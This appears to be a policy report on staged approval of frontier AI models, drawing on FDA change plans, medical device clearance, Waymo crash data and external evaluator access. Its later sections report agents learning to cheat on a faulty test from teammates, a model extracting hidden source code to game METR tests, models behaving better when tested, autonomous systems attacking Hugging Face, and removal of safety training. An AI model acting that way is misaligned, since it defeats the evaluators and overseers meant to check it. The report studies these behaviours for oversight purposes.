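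### A plan of permitted changes

The third option is for the regulator and the company to agree in advance on what the company may change. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It began accepting such plans for devices in 2020, and Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

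An FDA presentation lists three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. The numbers here are only examples.

1. The company describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from two more makes of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol that covers where the new images will come from, how it will retrain the software and what the new version must achieve. For instance, the new version must find at least 92% of pneumonia cases in a set of 2,000 new images, and at least 90% in every age group.
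3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including whether one could interfere with another.
4. It submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the plan becomes part of the device's official description.
5. When the company retrains the software, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission.
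6. If the new version fails, or the company wants to make a change that isn't in the plan, it needs a new submission.

The last two steps come from Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* explains that the plan covers significant changes that would otherwise require the company to go back to the FDA. The FDA still decides what counts as good enough, but it does so before the company develops the new version.

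Applied to the five changes, the three approaches give very different results:

| Change | Approve an exact version | Approve conditions of use | Approve a plan of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | New approval | No new approval | Release if it passes the agreed tests |
| Longer context | New approval | New approval only if the conditions limit length | Release if it passes, up to an agreed length |
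| Web access | New approval | New approval if the conditions exclude the web | Release for an agreed list of sites; otherwise new approval |
| Customer's fine-tune | New approval for each customer | No new approval if the use is the same | Release if the customer's version passes |
| New base model | New approval | No new approval if the use is the same | New approval |

The plan seems the best of the three for a frontier model. It lets the developer fix a security hole quickly, and it doesn't let a new base model through just because people will use it for the same things.

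A plan can sometimes cover even a new base model. The tool NHS England brought to the AI Airlock summarises patients' records at discharge. Its plan covered changes to prompts, reference data and the underlying model, and blocked any change that missed its thresholds. A new model might count as a minor change if it came from the same family and reasoned in a similar way, and as a major one otherwise. This is possible because the tool has one job, so its makers can check whether a summary is complete and free of invented content, whichever model wrote it.

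Setting the thresholds is still hard. Another product in the sandbox, used to detect cancer in tissue samples, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. A strict threshold could therefore block a good update in a bad week, but loosening it could let a worse version through. The MHRA found that a statistically detectable change is not the same as a medically important one. Draft UK regulations would allow change plans, but only for devices that an outside body has to check.

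### How 1,357 devices were cleared

Medical AI is the closest existing example of product approval for AI, and it shows how little evidence approval can require. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, though their own breakdown classes four of these trials as retrospective, meaning those four used existing data. Twelve devices had trial results posted on the public register.

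Only three devices had a trial that judged them mainly on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 trials.

The main reason is a route to market called 510(k), after a section of American law. A company using it has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The company has to do some testing, but it doesn't need a new clinical trial if it can show equivalence without one. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use a separate route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval with clinical evidence. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 of the 691 AI devices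 cleared by 2023 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of the AI devices in that field were cleared based on their similarity to a predicate device, with no clinical testing described.

The review probably missed some evidence, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries. That method would miss private studies and any trials the summaries didn't mention. The review also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which often reach the market by the same route. Accuracy can also be a reasonable endpoint, since software that measures the angle of a bone on an X-ray doesn't need a trial that counts deaths. The low number of trials does show that companies could sell the other devices without public evidence that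 they help patients, but those devices may still help.

Some AI devices have shown signs of trouble after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls. Nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance.

The 510(k) route also shows how small changes to a product can add up. Device B may be very similar to device A, and device C to device B, but C can be quite different from A, the only one that was properly tested. A frontier developer could likewise end up with a model quite different from the one it tested, through a series of modest updates that are each compared only with the version before. A change plan should therefore compare each new version with the last one that completed a trial.

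Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staged evidence for medical AI: tests on existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards to measure patient outcomes. But they acknowledge that developers update software so quickly that a version may be obsolete by the end of its trial.

### The FDA's pilot for generative AI

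The devices cleared so far don't show how to approve generative AI, the kind that writes text or holds a conversation. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised one that uses generative AI.

A pilot called TEMPO, which opened to companies in January 2026, lets some patients get such devices before the FDA authorises them. Selected companies can offer a digital health device this way only through a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the devices must support clinician-supervised care and must not pose a potential serious risk. The agency expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine. The companies collect data on how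 patients do, and the FDA expects them to use it to apply for authorisation later.

In July, the glucose-monitor company Dexcom became the first participant. The FDA announced this in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) and said it had not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices were effective for these uses. Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind followed.

Limbic's device is a voice agent that gives people with depression or anxiety 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that existing rules "were not written for generative AI in healthcare" (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). He said the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies.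 Cadence's software proposes starting a blood-pressure drug or changing the dose, and a clinician decides whether to prescribe. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* notes that these clinicians work for Cadence.

Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a short article on a digital health site, reports critics' complaint that the companies largely define their own safety boundaries. The complaint is only partly fair, because the FDA chooses the companies, considers the risks and suggests that candidates submit performance goals and a plan for analysing the results. That is more than any outside body required of Claude Mythos Preview. But the FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

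The pilot may also produce weak evidence. The FDA's description doesn't require a control group, and many people with depression improve over a few months whatever treatment they get. If Limbic updates its voice agent during the pilot, the FDA will also need to know which patients spoke to which version.

The pilot is part of a wider argument about when companies should have to produce evidence. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that current rules require new checks when a company changes a device's design, but generative AI can get worse without one.

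The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards were too loose. Closer monitoring would suit a product that keeps changing, but the FDA would have to enforce follow-up better than it has with drugs.

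### From a medical device to a general-purpose model

The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it. If a therapy service and a consumer chatbot ran on the same model, the FDA would examine only the therapy service. Yet MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models reported using one for mental health. Medical regulators therefore have useful experience approving particular uses of AI, but almost none approving a model that people can use for anything.

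Change plans could still work for general-purpose models, with broader tests. The maker of the pneumonia software knows which measure to track, but a developer that retrains a model to write better code may unintentionally make it better at hacking too. The plan would therefore need tests for dangerous abilities as well as for the intended improvement. If a score rose by more than an agreed amount, the model would go back to a consented trial, even if the developer considered the change minor. This depends on reliable warning signs of serious harm, which Carpenter and Ezell doubt researchers have.

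New base models would be hardest for such a system to handle. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release in July 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, by late October, about 16 weeks later, while the illustrative scheme takes 34 weeks. Developers would have a strong incentive to describe a new base model as an update to the old one, much as Uber classified its self-driving cars in a way that avoided California's permits. The regulator would need a definition of a new model that doesn't depend on what the developer calls it.

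## Whether limited exposure can reveal and contain the harms

Even if a model stays the same after its trial, the trial protects the public only if, during it, the model's harms appear among the few people using it and the developer keeps those harms from reaching everyone else.

### The rule of three

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has liver failure. The drug might still cause liver failure in one person in 5,000, because at that rate, a group of 3,000 would have no cases more often than not.

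It is possible to work out how common the harm could be without showing up. Let p be the chance that the drug causes liver failure in any one patient, and n the number of patients. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p. If the patients' results are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, the highest believable value of p is the one that makes this probability 5%:

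(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, a harm that should happen three times on average in a trial still has a 5% chance of not appearing at all. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for groups of more than 30 patients, at a time when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

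| Stage with no harm seen | Highest believable rate | Possible harm after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people take a drug | 1 in 1,000 people | 1,000 cases among 1 million patients |
| A company's cars drive 50,000 miles | 60 per million miles | 6,000 crashes in 100 million miles |
| A model handles 1 million sessions | 3 per million sessions | 300 cases a day at 100 million sessions a day |

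These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower or even zero. The drug limit applies only if all 3,000 people took the drug. If half took a placebo, the limit doubles to 1 in 500.

California's 50,000 test miles seem to be weak evidence about injuries. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo operates, so an injury-free test rules out only cars at least 16 times as dangerous as human drivers. A car five times as dangerous would have a 39% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. This is a good reason for the DMV to demand a safety case as well.

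The million sessions may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If they all come from 10,000 people, and the harm depends mainly on who is using the model, n is closer to 10,000 than to 1 million. The limit is then 3 in 10,000 people.

### Driving 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

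This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They said regulators would need other kinds of evidence, as well as rules that could change with the technology.

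Waymo says its cars had driven almost that far without a human driver by the end of June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles. It reached that total by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after the cars were already carrying the public.

The total isn't enough to answer the question about deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of traffic that included an empty Waymo at a red light. That death is weak evidence of how well Waymo's cars drive, but it means the calculation for a perfect record no longer applies. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

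Injuries are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

Waymo gets these figures by counting every injury crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault, from reports it must send to the federal road safety regulator. It compares them with police records of human crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adds to the human count an estimate for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo publishes the data so that others can check the results.

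The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, and it includes no cities with much snow. It combines many versions of the software, so the average could be good even if one update was dangerous. It also covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven relatively little on freeways. An excellent record on city streets was therefore no evidence that the cars could handle a construction zone on Route 101.

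Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reached a similar result by a different method. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They read the reports of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The estimate depends heavily on the researchers' judgment, and only 64 Waymo crashes met the standard. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in about half of those crashes, which partly explains why fewer people got hurt.

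There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. That evidence could not have existed when Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, after 65,000 miles without a safety driver.

### Expanding in steps

Early stages are good at catching common harms. If a model deletes important files for one user in 200, a trial with 1,500 users is almost certain to reveal it. Rarer harms will appear only as more people use the model, so the regulator has to keep watching for them and be ready to stop the expansion.

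The rule of three also gives a rough guide to how large each step should be. If a certain harm doesn't occur in a stage with n users, its rate is probably below 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many users, it should then produce at most about 3k cases. That limit is about six cases if the number of users doubles and about 300 if it grows a hundredfold.

By this measure, the illustrative scheme grows too fast. It goes from 1,500 people using the new model to 1 million accounts, so a harm that never appeared in the trial could happen 2,000 times in the next stage. Adding a stage with 40,000 users would reduce the worst case to about 80 occurrences in that stage and 75 in the next, but it would take several more weeks.

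Whether six cases are acceptable depends on the harm. A society can tolerate six lost spreadsheets, or perhaps even six serious injuries if the product prevents many more, but it can't rely on limited exposure to reveal a harm that must never happen even once.

### Where the calculation fails for AI

The rule of three assumes that each use is independent and that the product is as dangerous during the trial as afterwards. Both assumptions are roughly true of drug-induced liver failure, but they can fail for AI in several ways.

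People who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be in the trial. If one person in 100,000 would use it for a serious crime, a trial with 3,000 volunteers has a 97% chance of including none of them, and vetting the volunteers raises that chance further. Criminals also adapt. Once someone finds a way around a safeguard and posts it online, the rate of successful misuse can rise suddenly even though the model hasn't changed.

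Ziosi and colleagues say methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for frontier models, because what these models can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the other software around them. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A limited AI release can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Driverless cars can too, but a crash happens in a known place and often leaves a police report, so Waymo can count the pedestrians its cars injure. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email may never learn that a model wrote it. Surveying only a trial's volunteers would miss this victim, and the volunteers' consent forms don't protect people outside the trial.

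A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which would make any trial look more reassuring than it should.

Finally, some of the most feared events have never happened, so nobody knows how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell argue that it may be impossible to assign probabilities to some harms from AI, and that there may be others nobody has thought of. Testers who try to make a model misbehave concentrate on dangers they can imagine. Banks had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

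### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI systems can also influence one another. This matters most for agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, because companies increasingly run them in teams.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from their teammates. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which the instructions prohibited.

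Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see their teammates' submitted code. In these teams, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

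Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

These results have important limits. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well in some settings. In one experiment, two warnings reduced the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to two. The models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

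A trial in which each volunteer runs one agent on a separate computer could miss cheating that spreads between agents. In a connected network, 256 agents aren't 256 independent trials, because one instance of cheating can lead to dozens more. A regulator should therefore also require tests of agents working in groups. These tests are fairly easy to arrange because they don't put any volunteers at risk.

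### Tests that stand in for harm

A regulator can measure the risk of a disaster before one happens by testing whether a model has the abilities the disaster would require, much as doctors use surrogate endpoints. If a model can't find flaws in software even with expert help, it doesn't matter much how many of its users are criminals.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of test results, which shows that a developer can act on a model's dangers before there is a wave of attacks. Waiting for trial participants to commit crimes with the model would have been slower and much less informative.

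The main weakness is that nobody has checked most of these tests against real harm. Researchers could confirm that the amount of HIV in the blood predicts illness because many patients became ill. There have been too few AI catastrophes to check these tests the same way. A low score is also reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

Researchers can get closer to assessing real harm by measuring how much a model helps people do something difficult, often called "uplift". They give one group a model and another only ordinary resources, then compare how well the groups do.

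*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked on five biology tasks in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. About 5% of the people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without.

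The difference between the groups was well within the range of chance. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers combined the results for the separate tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

Written tests gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used language models to work on biology problems at a computer were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both results can be right, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. A regulator that relied only on the written test might greatly overestimate the immediate danger, but with only the laboratory trial it might miss how much knowledge the models could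 already provide.

A trial also needs to specify which users are the concern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that "uplift" is poorly defined unless researchers first describe the user, including their motives and resources. A model might help a beginner a lot but an expert hardly at all. In that study, the AI sometimes gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, confusing them substantially. The paper says that such studies don't currently have to produce a single go/no-go answer, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a model would need one.

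Trial results can also be out of date by the time they are published. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. Developers had released better models by then, so its encouraging result may not apply to any model people use now.

### Counting incidents after release

Incident reports can reveal harms that no trial anticipated, but they need careful design. Driverless cars have had a national reporting system since 2021, and researchers still find the data hard to use. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed duplicates and updates. Of the 736 incidents the researchers kept, 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

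In one study, researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because the other driverless-car companies hadn't published enough information about how far their cars had driven. The same problem would arise with AI. If one developer reports 20 serious incidents and another reports five, nobody can tell which model is safer without knowing how much people use each one. The developer with more reports may also be better at finding problems.

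An incident system for AI should therefore require developers to report usage as well as harm. It should also give each incident a single number and define severity the same way for every company. Teoh and colleagues similarly recommend that driverless-car companies report their mileage every month for each location and use the same injury scale as the police.

### Which harms a trial would catch

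A staged release is best suited to ordinary errors. They are fairly common, the user often notices them, and the harm from one, such as a deleted file, doesn't spread to other users. A staged release is less suited to errors that nobody notices, such as a slightly wrong dose in a medical summary, unless someone checks a sample of the model's work.

Effects on users' mental health are harder to measure, but a trial can still help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about two of 1,500 trial volunteers would have such conversations each week, as would about 1,500 of 1 million users in a capped release. Most of them might have felt the same without a chatbot, so showing whether the model is doing harm requires a control group, as it did with Vioxx and heart attacks.

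Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. A better trial could fix both problems, but it would have to last longer than four weeks to detect slow changes and include vulnerable people, whom researchers often exclude for their own protection.

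For cyber misuse, capability tests and paid attackers are more useful than volunteers. But if 200 paid attackers all fail, the rule of three only shows that the success rate is probably below 1.5%. If 10,000 criminals then try, up to 150 might succeed, and any of them could share the method with the rest. A limited release can still reduce the danger by giving defenders time to fix their software, but that doesn't show how large the danger is.

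Staged exposure is least suited to loss of control, in which a model pursues something its developer and users don't want and they can't stop it. A trial might reveal warning signs, such as a model trying to avoid monitoring, and the regulator should take them seriously. But nobody knows how often such behaviour leads to something worse. A model capable of escaping control could also do so during the trial, and limiting the number of users would then give no protection. Before the first stage begins, the developer therefore needs convincing evidence that the model will stay under control.

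So the second premise, that limited exposure can reveal and contain the harms, is largely true for ordinary errors and partly true for effects on mental health. But a regulator can learn very little about the risk of cyber misuse or loss of control from the number of people who have used a model safely.

### Getting the product back

The third premise is that the developer can keep exposure limited, which includes withdrawing the product if something goes wrong. Withdrawal is much easier for some products than for others.

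| Action | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a drug | New sales, and use of any pills that people return | Harm to people who took it; forgotten bottles at home |
| Grounding a robotaxi fleet | New rides | Injuries that have already happened |
| Switching off a hosted model | New requests | Code, instructions and stolen data that people already have |
| Withdrawing open weights | New downloads from the developer | Every copy that people have made, including altered ones |

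A robotaxi company can recall its product more easily than a drug company can, because it owns the cars and knows where they are. It can also withdraw them from one type of road, as Waymo did in November. Switching off a hosted model is easier still because there is nothing to collect. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone in June.

Toh and Jain mention that the developer of a hosted model can also limit how fast people use it and cut off particular users. In one respect, these controls make a hosted model better suited to staged release than a drug, since the developer can reduce 1 million accounts to 1,000 in an afternoon.

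Switching off a model doesn't undo harm it has already done. If someone has used it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital still has to deal with the attack. Some harms can also grow after the model is switched off, because stolen passwords and malicious code keep circulating. And if one person could cause a disaster, a release to 1,000 people might be almost as dangerous as a release to 1 million.

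Open weights remove nearly all of these controls. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. After that, the developer can't repair the altered model or find out who has it. Publishing weights has real benefits, including private use, independent research and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, but a regulator can't treat it as just another stage of release.

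A developer could still move to open weights gradually by offering the model through an API for a year, fixing the problems that users find, and only then publishing the weights. The hosted stage would provide useful evidence about errors but much weaker evidence about misuse, since the safeguards that worked during that year might be gone within a day of publication.

### Before the first outside user

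Limiting outside access also does not reduce the risks of internal use, which begins before any preview. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. During that period, a thief could have copied the weights, or the model could have damaged the company's own systems.

The number of employees may greatly understate the exposure. If 500 employees each run 20 agents, 10,000 copies of the model are at work, possibly with access to the developer's code and security tools. A cap on internal use should therefore limit the number of agents and what they can access, as well as the number of people. The capability tests also have to take place before internal use begins, because a regulator that waits for the preview would learn about the model only after the developer had relied on it for weeks.

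## Who would hold the gate, and what delay would cost

The fourth premise is that a gatekeeper outside the company can check the evidence and refuse to allow the release. Frontier developers run most of the tests on their own models, so a regulator that relied on those tests would need to know that the developer had run them properly and reported all the results.

### Checking that the tests were honest

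The FDA can check a drug company's results by sending inspectors to the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial, where they compare patients' medical records with the data in the company's application. Researchers must keep those records and let inspectors copy them. In 2002, inspectors visited an Alabama clinic that had enrolled about 400 people in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek. They found serious irregularities, and the doctor who ran the clinic later went to prison for falsifying data.

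The FDA rarely inspects trial sites. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected about 1% of them over six years. But even a small chance of inspection can deter fraud when the penalty is prison or a rejected drug.

A drug trial is hard to hide, but a test of an AI model may need only one employee and a rented computer. The employee could run a hacking test ten times and report only the most reassuring result. To prevent this, a regulator could require developers to register each test beforehand and keep full transcripts. The developer could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so officials could confirm that it released the same model it tested. Officials would still need to rerun some tests themselves and talk to staff without a manager present.

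The transcripts matter because a single summary figure can be very misleading. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

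OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about these tests. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in the company's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

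Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. This improves on the older terms under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Those terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

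But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and it used that right heavily in METR's next major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public couldn't check many of the reasons behind METR's views. A regulator could avoid this problem for its own decisions if the law let it see everything, as FDA reviewers can see trade secrets they may not publish.

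METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a regulator that examined four such questions at each of four developers every quarter would need about 34 full-time evaluators. That is a small staff compared with the thousands at the FDA's drug centre, but the regulator would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts.

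METR also questioned part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this view but couldn't make Anthropic act on it.

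OpenAI's terms are tighter. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first evaluators. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, can request redactions, and doesn't allow results about models it uses only internally to be published. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

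Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

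| | FDA trial inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement | Agreement |
| What they can examine | Trial records and patients' files | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Selected models, tests and records, for six weeks |
| Who can limit what the public sees | The FDA, under secrecy laws | Anthropic, by redacting | OpenAI, by requesting redactions or a delay |
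| What follows a bad finding | The FDA can reject the data or the drug | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |

Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and computing, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

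Even with full access, an evaluator wouldn't know what result counts as safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without an agreed protocol like the one an FDA inspector can check a trial against, an AI evaluator may have to work out what the protocol should have been.

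### Open weights, foreign rivals and internal use

A regulator that judges the evidence perfectly could still have little effect if people can get the same abilities from a model it doesn't control. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

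In the illustrative scheme, a new American model reaches general release after 34 weeks. If DeepSeek has estimated the gap correctly and it stays the same, anyone could download a roughly equal model after 13 to 26 weeks, before the American one had finished its stages.

The gate would still reduce ordinary errors, because most people use whatever their employer or phone provides. The government could also ban cloud companies from hosting unapproved models and hospitals from using them. This wouldn't stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights, so against misuse the gate would mainly give defenders a few extra months. It might give them somewhat longer if open-weight developers train their models partly on the leading models' answers, since they can't do that until they have access to those models.

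Foreign rivals that sell through an app or an API are easier to control. A Swiss drug company needs FDA approval to sell in the United States, and Congress could apply the same rule to foreign AI developers. American companies and their foreign rivals would then face the same delay in the United States, though not in other countries. Some American companies might move their research abroad, as Uber moved its car tests to Arizona, but they would still need approval to serve American customers.

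China already has a gate. Loesel (2026) explains in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that since 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it can launch a generative AI service for the public. The rules cover only services for people in China, so they limit developers' freedom to release models at home but do little to protect people elsewhere who download Chinese weights.

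A gate at public release also wouldn't cover a company's internal use of its models. In summer 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

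Internal use also weakens the penalty for failing. A drug company earns nothing from a drug it can't sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software and help build the next model. If a regulator blocked only public release, the company could still get many of the model's benefits, and some of the danger would remain.

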